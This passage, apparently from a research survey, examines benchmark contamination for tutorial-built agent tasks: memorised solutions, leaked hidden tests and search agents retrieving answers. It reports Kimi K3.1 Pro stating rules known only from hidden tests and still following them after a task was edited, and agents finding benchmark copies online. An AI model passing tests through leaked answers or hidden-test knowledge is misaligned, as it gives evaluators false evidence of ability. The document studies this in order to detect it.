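A public tutorial isn't necessarily in a model's training data. Many developers keep their training data secret, so Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues studied StarCoder, a family of code models whose training data are public. They screened about 1.7 trillion pairs, each made of a benchmark item and a piece of training data. Their software split both texts into overlapping sequences of two tokens (words or symbols) and flagged pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. This similarity is the number of different sequences the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The software used a hashing shortcut to avoid calculating it for every pair. Two experienced programmers then judged each of the 6,643 flagged pairs.

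On average, only 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks had leaked, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. But all of QuixBugs, a small set of programs to repair, was in the training data, as was 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

These low averages are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence about a 2026 model, whose training data are probably much larger. The method would also miss most tutorials, because a narrator's explanation shares few two-token sequences with a finished scene file. Zhou and colleagues found that one cause of high leakage is drawing a benchmark from the same repositories as the training data. That could easily happen with GameDevBench too.

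### What models have memorised

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of recall. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the issue, the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that the fix had deleted. GPT-5.2, given a short phrase from another issue, produced the two lines that the real fix added to Django, a web framework.

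GPT-5.2 put the two lines in the wrong place, although OpenAI calls its answer the exact fix. The real fix first checks for a username under an alternative name and stops only if it finds none. GPT-5.2's version stops before checking, so some valid logins would fail. Evidently, a model can remember the wording of a solution and still need some understanding to use it.

GPT-5 knew the answers when it wrote its questions, so its questions could have revealed some of them. OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions, but it doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each could reproduce. The examples therefore show that memorisation happens, but not how common it is.

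Qin and colleagues measured how common it is by testing four public base models on 20 benchmarks. Base models have completed pretraining, the main stage of training, but not the later stage that makes them useful assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after its answer until it reached a length limit. Base models tend to continue in the same format, so it is normal for them to write more questions. Qin and colleagues checked whether those questions were in the same test set but not in the prompt.

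Under their matching rule, the model had to reproduce the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing were allowed, but paraphrases didn't count, nor did correct programs that differed from the reference solution.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises, while Tencent's Hy3-preview reproduced only 6.7%. After answering one exercise, ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble".

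| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score on the 20 benchmarks | Average with reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Results varied as much between benchmarks as between models. None of the four models reproduced a single complete item from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On WinoGrande, each reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items, but Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of leakage. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can guess the other.

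The strict rule probably misses a lot of memorisation. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which has largely the same exercises as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. The model had clearly memorised the exercises, yet most didn't count as matches. A tutorial-built task differs from its source far more than HumanEval+ differs from HumanEval, so this method would probably find nothing even if a model had memorised the tutorial.

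A model also can't always use what it has memorised. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but not read. The programs' code is public, but Vetto argues that a model may have seen it and still be unable to retrieve it when starting from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. The comparison is an analogy rather than a measurement, but it applies to tutorials too. A model might recall a lesson's code when the prompt names the lesson, but not when the prompt just asks for an animated crusader.

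### Whether recall changes the result

Prathifkumar and colleagues tested whether models know things about SWE-bench Verified that they couldn't work out from the prompt. They gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 only the text of an issue, without the project's code or file list, and asked which files the fix would change. The models named every correct file for 65% and 63% of the issues. On three comparison sets, also from popular Python projects, they did so for 8% to 19% of issues.

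Part of the gap may instead exist because fixes in the comparison sets usually change more files, which would make naming all of them harder. Prathifkumar and colleagues don't report the number of files. When one correct file was enough, the gap was smaller but still large: the models succeeded on 71% to 73% of SWE-bench Verified and 30% to 45% of the other sets. The gap nearly disappeared in one comparison where the models also received a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 then found at least one correct file for 84% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 87% of those in a set from January 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The models may also have learned the layout of SWE-bench's twelve famous projects better, which could happen even if they hadn't been trained on the tasks.

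How closely a tutorial-built task matches its source depends on what the builder changed. Each task in Spider2-V differs from its source guide in at least two ways, so a model that repeated the guide would fail. The crusader task keeps the lesson's drawings and animation names, so recalling the finished project would help a model a lot.

The hardest thing to show is that a model would have failed without recall. Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder-7B's success rate was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the rest of APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises. But the most widely copied exercises may also be the easiest. StarCoder-7B is also weak by current standards, and a stronger model would solve more of the leaked problems without recall.

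One of OpenAI's examples is more convincing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, often because the tests required something the issue didn't mention. In one Django task, the tests needed a new setting called `edit_only`. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that a setting of that name had perhaps been introduced "around 4.1 or 4.2", which is information from Django's release notes. It apparently hadn't needed to memorise the task or its tests. Release notes are ordinary documentation, much like a tutorial, so this is evidence that recalling a public source can be enough to solve a task.

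The rescoring by Qin and colleagues is less informative about this than it looks. They marked every reproduced item wrong but still counted it in the total, which moved ERNIE from first place to last. This treats the model as if it would have failed every item it had memorised. On OpenBookQA, a set of simple science questions, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. But it had reproduced 85.4% of the questions, so it must have answered about 97% of the remaining 14.6% correctly. By the same calculation, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got about 92% of the reproduced items right and 86% of the others.

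ERNIE may therefore be able to answer most of these questions without recall, or it may also have memorised many that the strict rule missed. The data fit both explanations, so the rescored average is a worst case, not an estimate of the model's real ability. The study still gives a good reason to distrust ERNIE's lead. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. On HumanEval, though, removing the problems ERNIE reproduced would leave only six.

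### Models that know the hidden tests

Agents can also show signs of having seen a benchmark's tests before. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported on how Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3.1 Pro behaved on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of the report, in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

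Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work. K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) while solving them normally, compared with 1 for K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 for K3.

An automatic judge identified these rules, and some may be good guesses. In one task, a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests check. Textbooks give conventional ranges for choir voices, so a model could arrive at plausible ones by itself. Guessing is a weaker explanation for what happened in a task about radioactivity in food. The model considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to apply it, but it wrongly decided that its instructions prohibited this and submitted an answer that the hidden test accepts. The experiment with the edited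 task is also strong evidence against guessing, because a model that was only guessing should have followed the new text.

The exposure probably came late in training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with rewards for success). If that practice included the benchmark's tasks or close copies, the model could have learned the hidden rules from the rewards. Publishing the tests for tutorial-based tasks creates the same risk, even if no tutorial was in the pretraining data.

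### Newly written tasks

One way to keep solutions out of the training data is to write tasks that have never had a public solution. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) has 113 programming tasks in five languages. The tasks are based on real open-source projects, but according to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the builders wrote them from scratch and never contributed the solutions to those projects. Agents also have no internet access while they work. A model's training data may cover the projects well, but it couldn't have included the solutions when DeepSWE came out.

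Scores on DeepSWE differ greatly from those on older benchmarks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39% of SWE-bench Pro and none of DeepSWE, and suggests that contamination may have raised the SWE-bench Pro score. But DeepSWE's tasks are also longer and harder, which could by itself explain the difference. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 because OpenAI's probe found less recall there, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

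New tasks also stop protecting against leakage once they are published. Datacurve published DeepSWE on 30 May 2026 with a folder of tests for each task, so developers could have included those tests in the training data of any model trained after that date. Pigott (2026) therefore released only 24 of the 100 newly written tasks in the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* benchmark and held back the other 76.

Scores on altered copies of DeepSWE's tasks hint at what happened after publication. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and adjusts the hidden solutions and tests to fit. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 percentage points, from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points,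 from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Qin and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models are overfitted to familiar tasks. That is plausible, but the altered tasks also have an extra requirement, which might make them harder even for a model that had seen neither version. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so they weren't relying mainly on memorised solutions.

Builders of tutorial-based benchmarks can take only some of these precautions. They can keep their tasks and tests private, but the tutorial and its finished project are already public. They could record new tutorials, as Jang and colleagues did for VideoWebArena, but they would lose the ready-made material that makes tutorials attractive.

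### Learning from a tutorial and remembering its answer

People learn Godot from tutorials too, and nobody would call it cheating if a developer had studied the KidsCanCode lesson. A model likewise shouldn't be penalized for learning general methods from that lesson. Someone who understands it can animate a wizard from a different set of drawings, and a score meant to predict work on new projects should include that ability.

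Remembering the lesson's own project shouldn't count, because a developer with a new project has no finished version to remember. GPT-5.2's recall of the release notes shouldn't count either, for a similar reason. A Django developer may well read release notes, but these described a version that didn't exist yet when somebody first had to fix the issue. The same tutorial can therefore teach a model a legitimate skill and also give it the answer, and a pass on the original task doesn't show which one the model used.

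Recall can raise a model's score noticeably even when the model fails many of the tasks. Suppose a model can pass a share *r* of the tasks from memory, and would pass a share *p* of any group of tasks without recall. Its score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, so recall has added *r*(1 − *p*). For a given *r*, recall adds more when *p*, and therefore the score, is lower. If *r* is 10% and *p* is 30%, the score is 37%, and 7 points of it come from recall. If *p* is 90%, recall adds only 1 point, because the model would have solved most of the remembered tasks anyway.

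A few points can matter when models have similar scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI, the best reported score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months.

### A test for tutorial-built tasks

Researchers could measure the effect of recall by comparing a model's scores on the original tasks with its scores on variants that have different correct answers. If the model has memorized the answer to an original task, it should do worse on the variant. But variants may also be harder than the originals, as MaxxBench's might be, and that would lower scores too.

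A second comparison can correct for this. The researchers would build tasks in the same way from tutorials published before and after the model's training cutoff, then make variants of both. The model can't have seen the newer tutorials, so any drop between their originals and variants comes from the added difficulty. A larger drop for the older tutorials suggests recall:

recall effect = (old originals − old variants) − (new originals − new variants)

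Suppose a model passes 60% of the old originals and 45% of their variants, and 50% of the new originals and 42% of their variants. The drops are 15 and 8 points, so recall accounts for about 7 points on the old originals. Comparing only the old and new originals would have given 10 points, but part of that gap might be because the newer tutorials teach harder things.

If the tutorial's finished project contains both a walking and a running animation, a model that remembers the project can also do a variant that swaps one for the other. A better variant would use a drawing sheet or layout that the tutorial never used. The newer tutorials must also have new content, because a video from last month may repeat a popular lesson from three years ago, with the same free drawings.

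The test needs many tasks. If each of the four groups has *n* tasks, each run once and with pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the recall effect is about 1/√*n*, ignoring the pairing of originals and variants. With 75 tasks per group, that is 11.5 percentage points, too large to detect a 7-point effect. For that effect to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 800 tasks. Pairing the tasks and running each several times would reduce this number, but a benchmark the size of GameDevBench could probably detect only a large effect.

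No one seems to have published this test for tutorial-built tasks. GameDevBench has variants, and most agents score lower when the variants are included. But Chi and colleagues didn't separate the tutorials by date, so the scores could be lower either because the variants' pictures are harder to understand or because remembering the tutorial helps less. YouTube shows when each video was posted, so other researchers could sort the video-based tasks by date without building anything new.

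## When the solver can consult the tutorial

A tutorial that was not in a model's training data may still reach the model during the test, because the builders supply it or the model finds it on the web. In an open-book evaluation, the model receives the tutorial or is allowed to look it up. In a closed-book evaluation, it has only the instruction, the starting state and what it learned in training.

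An open-book score reflects how well the solver follows guidance and adapts it to the task, while a closed-book score reflects how well it works without guidance. A company that will give its agents a manual for every program needs the open-book score, and one whose in-house software has no manual needs the closed-book score. If an agent finds the tutorial for 30 out of 100 tasks and nobody records which ones, the score mixes the two abilities and doesn't describe either.

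### Benchmarks that come with a video

AssistGUI gives the solver the tutorial video as part of the task. Gao and colleagues chose popular videos of up to five minutes and wrote one request for each. Some requests differ from the video in a detail, such as the text to type, so the solver has to adapt the steps. In one example, the video explains how to blur a clip, and the request names a particular file and a blur level of 30. The paper's GPT-4 agent listed the steps from the video's subtitles and then rewrote them to fit the request. It used the right file and blur level but kept a closing step from the video that the request didn't need.

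The agent completed 46 of the 100 tasks with the subtitles and 37 without them. Seven of the nine extra successes were in design programs such as After Effects. In file management, where there are few ways to do a job, the subtitles made no difference. Non-experts who watched each video once completed 85% of the tasks. The agent had the narrator's words but not the video's images, which may explain part of its shortfall. It also had trouble carrying out actions such as selecting a single word in a filename.

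VideoWebArena uses videos in two ways. In its 1,621 "skill retention" tasks, the video demonstrates a procedure that the solver can apply. For example, the video shows how to buy the cheapest item in a category, and the task is to buy the cheapest red blanket. In the other 400 tasks, called "factual retention", the solver needs a detail from the video, as in "Take me to the first red vehicle listing that appears in the video." These tasks can't sensibly be made closed-book, because the website doesn't show which red vehicle listing appeared first in the video.

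For each factual task, Jang and colleagues also asked directly about the detail the task required. GPT-4o, working from 30 frames and a transcript, answered 45.8% of these questions correctly but completed only 11.0% of the tasks. It therefore failed many tasks even though it could find the detail, which a single open-book score would not have shown.

The videos made GPT-4o worse at the skill tasks. Its success rate fell from 14.9% to 9.9% on the tasks from WebArena and from 19.8% to 9.5% on those from VisualWebArena, so it lost about a third of its successes on the first set and half on the second. The same videos helped people, whose success rate rose from 82.6% to 93.1% on the WebArena tasks and from 72.7% to 88.6% on the VisualWebArena tasks. People also needed only about half as many steps on the WebArena tasks.

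Jang and colleagues think the extra material distracted the model from its other instructions. For example, it tried to click a button by name when it had to give the button's number. The size of the drop is uncertain, though. They tested GPT-4o on only some of the tasks and give no step counts for the runs without a video, so the two scores may not cover the same tasks.

A more recent experiment suggests that an open-book score also depends on how researchers present the tutorial. In *Video-as-Experience*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested a model with about 9 billion parameters on OSWorld. Putting the tutorial videos directly into its input lowered its success rate from 43.5% to 38.7%. When a version trained for the purpose first wrote a short guide from each video, the rate rose to 45.6%.

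### What a tutorial adds for stronger models

Nguyen and colleagues tested three Qwen models on the same 360 OSWorld tasks with and without a tutorial. The last column below is the gain from the tutorial divided by the failure rate without it.

| Model | Action limit | Success without tutorial | Success with tutorial | Gain in points | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 29.0% | 40.6% | 11.6 | 16% |
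| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 34.5% | 45.6% | 11.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15 | 42.5% | 47.8% | 5.3 | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 44.9% | 51.7% | 6.8 | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 57.4% | 60.7% | 3.3 | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 | 65.7% | 68.2% | 2.5 | 7% |

An agent could not have found most of these tutorials. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 250 of them after seeing the task, so they were closer to advice on that specific task than to a published tutorial. The other 110 came from the web, but an annotator had checked each one. An agent searching by itself would often do worse, since it might pick a page that doesn't cover the task.

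In one comparison, tutorials written for the task helped no more than tutorials from the web. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini write tutorials for the 110 tasks that had web tutorials too, and a reviewer who compared 20 pairs preferred Gemini's version in 17. Yet when Qwen3-VL-32B proposed three actions at each step and then chose among them, it succeeded on 72.6% of the tasks with the web tutorials and 71.4% with Gemini's, a difference that is not significant. On the 110 tasks with web tutorials alone, the gain was still smaller for stronger models, at 12.1 points for the weakest and 4.3 for the strongest, so the shrinking is not just a side effect of using tutorials written by a model.

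Tutorials may help stronger models less partly because those models have fewer failures left to fix. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gain also shrinks as a share of those failures. A stronger model may already know how to do common jobs in popular programs, and its remaining failures may be of a kind that a tutorial doesn't prevent. In a related experiment, agents had a tutorial and could preview the results of their actions, and their most frequent fault was misjudging whether the task was finished.

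Strong models can still benefit from tutorials. On 169 tasks in specialised scientific software, tutorials raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 29.0% to 44.2%. In KAlgebra, a mathematics program, its score rose from 46.2% to 79.6%. Gemini wrote all of these tutorials, so the result shows the value of help written for the task. Still, it suggests that familiarity with the software matters more than the model's general strength.

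We also can't tell from a small gain whether the model has a general skill or has memorised the pages that Gemini consulted. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

Even with a tutorial, the solver needs some understanding of its own. One of the scientific tasks was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program. The tutorial gave several ways to do this, and the agent tried the keyboard shortcut. The shortcut failed because the agent hadn't first clicked on the view of space, a step the tutorial left out. The agent used up its five actions before it could try another way.

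Comparing a solver's scores with and without a tutorial is fair only if nothing else changes. Sun and colleagues credit guidance from videos with a relative improvement of 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on OSWorld. The model normally scored 61.7%. It scored 67.7% without any tutorials when it could check its own work and try up to three times. Adding tutorials to that setup gave 67.4% or 68.7%, depending on which model summarised the videos. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the checking and the extra attempts. On a second benchmark, CUA-Gym, the tutorials added a little over 2 points.

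### Agents that find the source or the answer

An agent with web access may find a task's answer or source while working on the task. This is called search-time contamination. Unlike the contamination discussed so far, it doesn't involve the training data, so it can affect a model whose training ended before the benchmark existed.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured how often search agents retrieve copies of the benchmarks they are being tested on. The researchers ran three of Perplexity's agents on three benchmarks, logged every page the agents retrieved, and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The rate was 1.0% to 1.2%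 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

To find out whether the copies mattered, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because only about 3% of the questions were affected, this changes the overall score by roughly half a percentage point or less. But the check covered a single website and recognised copies only by their addresses, so it probably missed some copies.

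Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. But date filters are a weak safeguard. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using questions that ask a model to forecast events whose outcomes are already known. Google's filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. With tutorial-built tasks, even a perfect filter set to the benchmark's release date would let the tutorial through, because the tutorial is older than the benchmark.

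Han and colleagues define the problem to include only clues that come from the benchmark itself, such as a copy of its questions and answers. This leaves out the tutorial and finished project that the benchmark was made from, even though an agent that downloads the finished project has most of the reference solution.

A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a broader definition. It distinguishes between finding signs of the benchmark, finding the question's context (for example, the article the question was written from) and finding the answer. For a task built from a tutorial, the tutorial would be the context and the finished project would contain the answer.

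Wang and colleagues tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and estimated that search-time contamination raised scores by up to 4%. On MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian entrance exams, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was about 97.5% when it found the answer without the question's exact context, and 84.4% when it found only signs of the benchmark.

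Finding the context without the answer didn't reliably help. On MedMCQA, accuracy in those cases was only 61.7%. The agent may have searched longest on the questions it found hardest, which would make the context look less useful than it was. The result is also weak evidence about tutorials, because Wang and colleagues detected context by checking how much of the question's wording appeared on a page. A tutorial explains how to do the task but rarely contains its wording.

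Context also tended to lead to the answer. On four of the five benchmarks tested, an agent that had found the context was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later point in its search. A tutorial page may itself link to the finished project.

A model that finds the answers online may not score much higher as a result. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But the model scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The answers can't have added much to its score, because it already knew nearly all of them.

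The result most relevant to tutorial-built tasks comes from another agent, Valyu, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical articles. It found none of the MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A search tool that covers a benchmark's source will often find that source. Whether that is a fault depends on the evaluation. PubMedQA was designed as an open-book test and normally gives the solver the abstract of the relevant article, so an agent that finds the abstract during a closed-book version has the material it was originally meant to have.

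Researchers can check an agent's searches afterwards if they keep the logs. *Agent2World* (2025) presents a system that writes small simulated worlds as code, in which one agent searches the web for information. The paper compared everything this agent retrieved with the reference solutions, looking for any shared run of ten words or symbols, and found none in the 32 tasks of one benchmark or the 18 of another. This check takes little effort and catches direct copying. It would miss an agent that read a tutorial and followed its steps, because the narrator's words don't appear in the finished project. For tutorial-built tasks, researchers would also have to search the logs for the tutorial's address and title.

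An agent that is supposed to search may also rely on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this with questions about facts from the last 90 days, modelled on the older search benchmark BrowseComp. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model scored under 2% on the new questions without search. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved a similar share of both sets in about the same time, so the new questions don't seem harder. Part of the models' success on BrowseComp must have come from what they already knew. Likewise, an agent given a tutorial may pass the task without relying on it.

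### One Godot task under three conditions

Suppose a task asks an agent to animate the hero from the walking frames in hero.png, and the task comes from a video whose description links to the finished project. Researchers could run the same agent on this task under three conditions, keeping the starting state, tests and limits the same.

With no network, the agent has only the project and Godot. To pass, it has to know how Godot stores an animation and pick out the walking frames from the sheet. Over many such tasks, the score estimates how well the agent works unaided, though some passes may rely on recall from training.

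With documentation only, the agent can also read a saved copy of Godot's official manual, much as agents in Spider2-V could consult the software makers' documents. The manual explains how to set up an animated character but doesn't give the positions of the frames in hero.png. The score therefore measures how well the agent finds general information and applies it to a particular project. Of the three conditions, this is probably the closest to a developer's ordinary work. Because the manual includes lessons of its own, the researchers would first have to check that the benchmark wasn't built from any of them.

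If the agent has the source video, it may hear the narrator say, "Select the second row." It no longer has to find the walking frames, but it still has to turn a mouse demonstration into changes to a file. The score measures how well the agent follows guidance that fits the task exactly, which people rarely have. A variant that requires the jumping animation would test whether the agent can adapt the guidance. The researchers would also have to withhold the finished project, or the agent could pass by copying the scene file.

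Comparing the results can show what the agent lacked. If it usually fails offline but passes with the manual, it probably lacked general knowledge of Godot. If it passes only with the video, it may have been unable to find the frames. If it fails even with the video, more information probably won't help, and the researchers should check how it handles images and files, or whether the test is faulty. They would need several runs under each condition, because an agent can pass once and fail the next time.

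The same agent with unrestricted web access could end up in any of these conditions, or find the finished project, and the outcome could vary by task. This matters for GameDevBench because its tutorials and their projects are public, and Chi and colleagues tested agents in command-line programs such as Claude Code, which can often search the web. Anyone who reports a score from such a program should state whether search was on, which sites were blocked and how often the agent opened the tutorial or its project.

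## Whether a task asks for what the tutorial teaches

A task can leak nothing about the solution and still require something the tutorial doesn't teach. For example, a video might teach walking while the task also requires a jump. The builder then can't cite the tutorial as evidence that people learn to do this task, even if an agent can easily manage the jump and the tests for it are sound. Having that evidence is much of the reason for starting from a tutorial.

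### Additions and omissions

Transcript-grounding requires every instruction in a task to have support in the tutorial's transcript. A reviewer splits each instruction into single requirements and looks for a passage that supports each one. For example, a task might ask for an animation named *walk*, made of eight frames, that plays while the player holds the right arrow key. If the narrator says "I'll call this one walk" and later "it should play when we press right", those passages support the name and the key, but the reviewer still has to find one that supports the eight frames.

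Grounding every requirement in the transcript prevents a task from adding material the tutorial doesn't cover, but the task can still omit the lesson's main point, which is also drift. A reviewer can check for additions by measuring the share of the task's requirements that the transcript supports, and for omissions by measuring the share of the lesson's essential points that the task requires.

If GameDevBench's crusader task comes from the KidsCanCode lesson, it has both kinds of drift. It adds the Floating mode and the collision shape and omits the code for choosing a direction.

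Additions are easier to judge than omissions, because a reviewer only has to check whether the tutorial contains a relevant passage, while judging an omission requires deciding what is essential. A builder may also divide a long tutorial among several tasks, so it is fairer to look for omissions across all of them. Some omissions in GameDevBench are deliberate. For tasks about building scenes, Chi and colleagues used a version of their repair prompt that forbids requiring script edits.

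### Faithful copies of mistakes

A task can be grounded in its tutorial and still be wrong. The printed code in the KidsCanCode lesson misnames a variable. A task that copied the error would be faithful to the text, but a solver that followed it would produce a broken game. If the builder corrects the name, the task departs from the text but matches what the lesson's writer meant.

Builders should make such corrections and record them, so that a later reviewer can tell whether a departure from the tutorial was deliberate. Running the reference solution helps to show whether a task is correct, but builders can check whether it is grounded only by comparing it with the tutorial.

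A statement can also be right where the tutorial applies and wrong elsewhere. One procedure that Chang and colleagues extracted for How2Everything explains how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. It includes a 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond, and their judge marked an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro as a failure for omitting it. The rule presumably comes from one country's law, but the stated goal doesn't name a country.

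### GameDevBench's rules about sources

The rules Chi and colleagues gave their agents about sources don't fully agree. The drafting guide requires evidence from the transcript or the repository for each step of an instruction. It also calls the repository "ground truth" and tells the agent to consult it when the transcript is unclear. But under the repair-stage checklist, the instructions "must be a subset of the tutorial transcript", and the agent has to pair each one with a passage.

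A setting that appears only in the project therefore satisfies the drafting rule but breaks the repair rule. The checklist has a space for explaining instructions that aren't in the transcript, so the repairing agent could presumably explain the setting there and keep it.

The published tasks suggest that details found only in the original projects often remained in the tasks. A narrator is unlikely to read out the exact camera position in the task with the five floating balls. Another task asks for the menus of a horror game, with panel edges at offsets such as −205 and −196, a font size of 31 and a label reading "By Bonkahe", apparently a credit to the project's maker. One panel is named *RestartMenu*, but the task then asks for a reference to a *DeathMenu*, a mismatch that may also come from the original project. Such details make the tests exact, but they describe how one example looked,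 while the lesson was presumably how to build a menu.

A repository can contain far more than its tutorial teaches. It is still worth trusting because it contains what worked, and a coding agent can search it much more easily than half an hour of speech. The guide also warns against ignoring the transcript, because the repository shows "what" while the transcript explains "why".

Suppose a video is the third in a series of ten, and its description links to the repository for the finished game. The third video teaches a single jump, and the seventh adds a double jump. The drafting agent finds the double-jump code in the repository and writes a task that asks for a double jump. The third video never mentions one, but a check of only the code and tests would find nothing wrong, because the reference solution passes, the starting state fails, every test matches a sentence of the instruction,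 and the task's code comes from the repository.

The same could happen with a feature that nobody explains in any video, such as a save system the presenter copied from an older game. A builder could lower the risk by using the version of the project from the day the video came out, since repositories usually keep their history. This would exclude the later double jump but not the save system.

Comparing the task with the transcript would expose both, but it would also flag things that the tutorial did teach. If the presenter silently drags a shadow under the hero, the shadow is in the project and missing from the transcript, just like the double jump. Somebody has to watch the video to tell the two apart. Under GameDevBench's published directions, human reviewers check whether a task is solvable and clear, but they aren't asked to watch the video. The directions mention the tutorial only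 to have stray references to it removed.

### What a transcript leaves out

Silent actions are probably common in software videos. *AutoCue* (2026), a study of how to make such actions visible, sorts them into mouse actions, keyboard actions and combinations of the two. Some presenters add a circle around the cursor or a label such as "Double click" in a corner of the screen. These cues help viewers but don't appear in a transcript of the speech.

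Presenters also point with the cursor, so an instruction like "click here" is useless to someone who reads only the words. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark in which users describe changes to a web page aloud, gives a model a silent screen recording and a transcript full of words such as "this" and "here". The model has to match each spoken step with the position of the cursor and rewrite it so that somebody who never saw the video could find the right part of the page.

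Speech recognition also introduces errors. It might turn "AnimatedSprite2D" into "animated sprite to D", which a language model would easily correct, or "fifteen" into "fifty", which the model might leave uncorrected. A task builder who checks a value of 50 against the transcript would then find a quotation that supports it, although the speaker said fifteen.

Later corrections cause a subtler problem. A narrator might set the hero's speed to 200 and say ten minutes later, "That's too slow, let's make it 300." A passage in the tutorial supports a task that asks for 200, but the narrator has since changed the value, so the reviewer has to check that nothing later in the video overrides the quoted passage. Similarly, in Omni2Web, if the user undoes a step, the model must state what the user finally wanted.

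Some newer methods for making training material use the video's visuals as well as its speech. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a model uses a timestamped transcript and sampled frames to divide the video into tasks, each with a start and an end. It infers each task's goal from the narration, the visuals, the program in use and the changes on the screen. It also skips advertisements, talking heads and slide-only explanations. This removes a lot of clutter, but it may also remove the main idea if the presenter explains it on a slide.

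*T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a more detailed record, in which a model notes the time, the exact button or icon, and what visibly changed for every action in a video. When an action repeats, the model must name the button again instead of writing "the same button". A reviewer could use this record to trace a requirement to something the presenter did but didn't mention.

Recordings of a command line avoid most of these difficulties. *TerminalWorld* (2026) uses recordings that store commands and the computer's responses as text, so nothing on the screen is missing. For each of 9,492 recordings, a language model removed typing mistakes and failed attempts, then wrote an instruction and a reference solution. The model still had to infer what the person wanted, which the commands don't always show.

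### Measurements from older instructional videos

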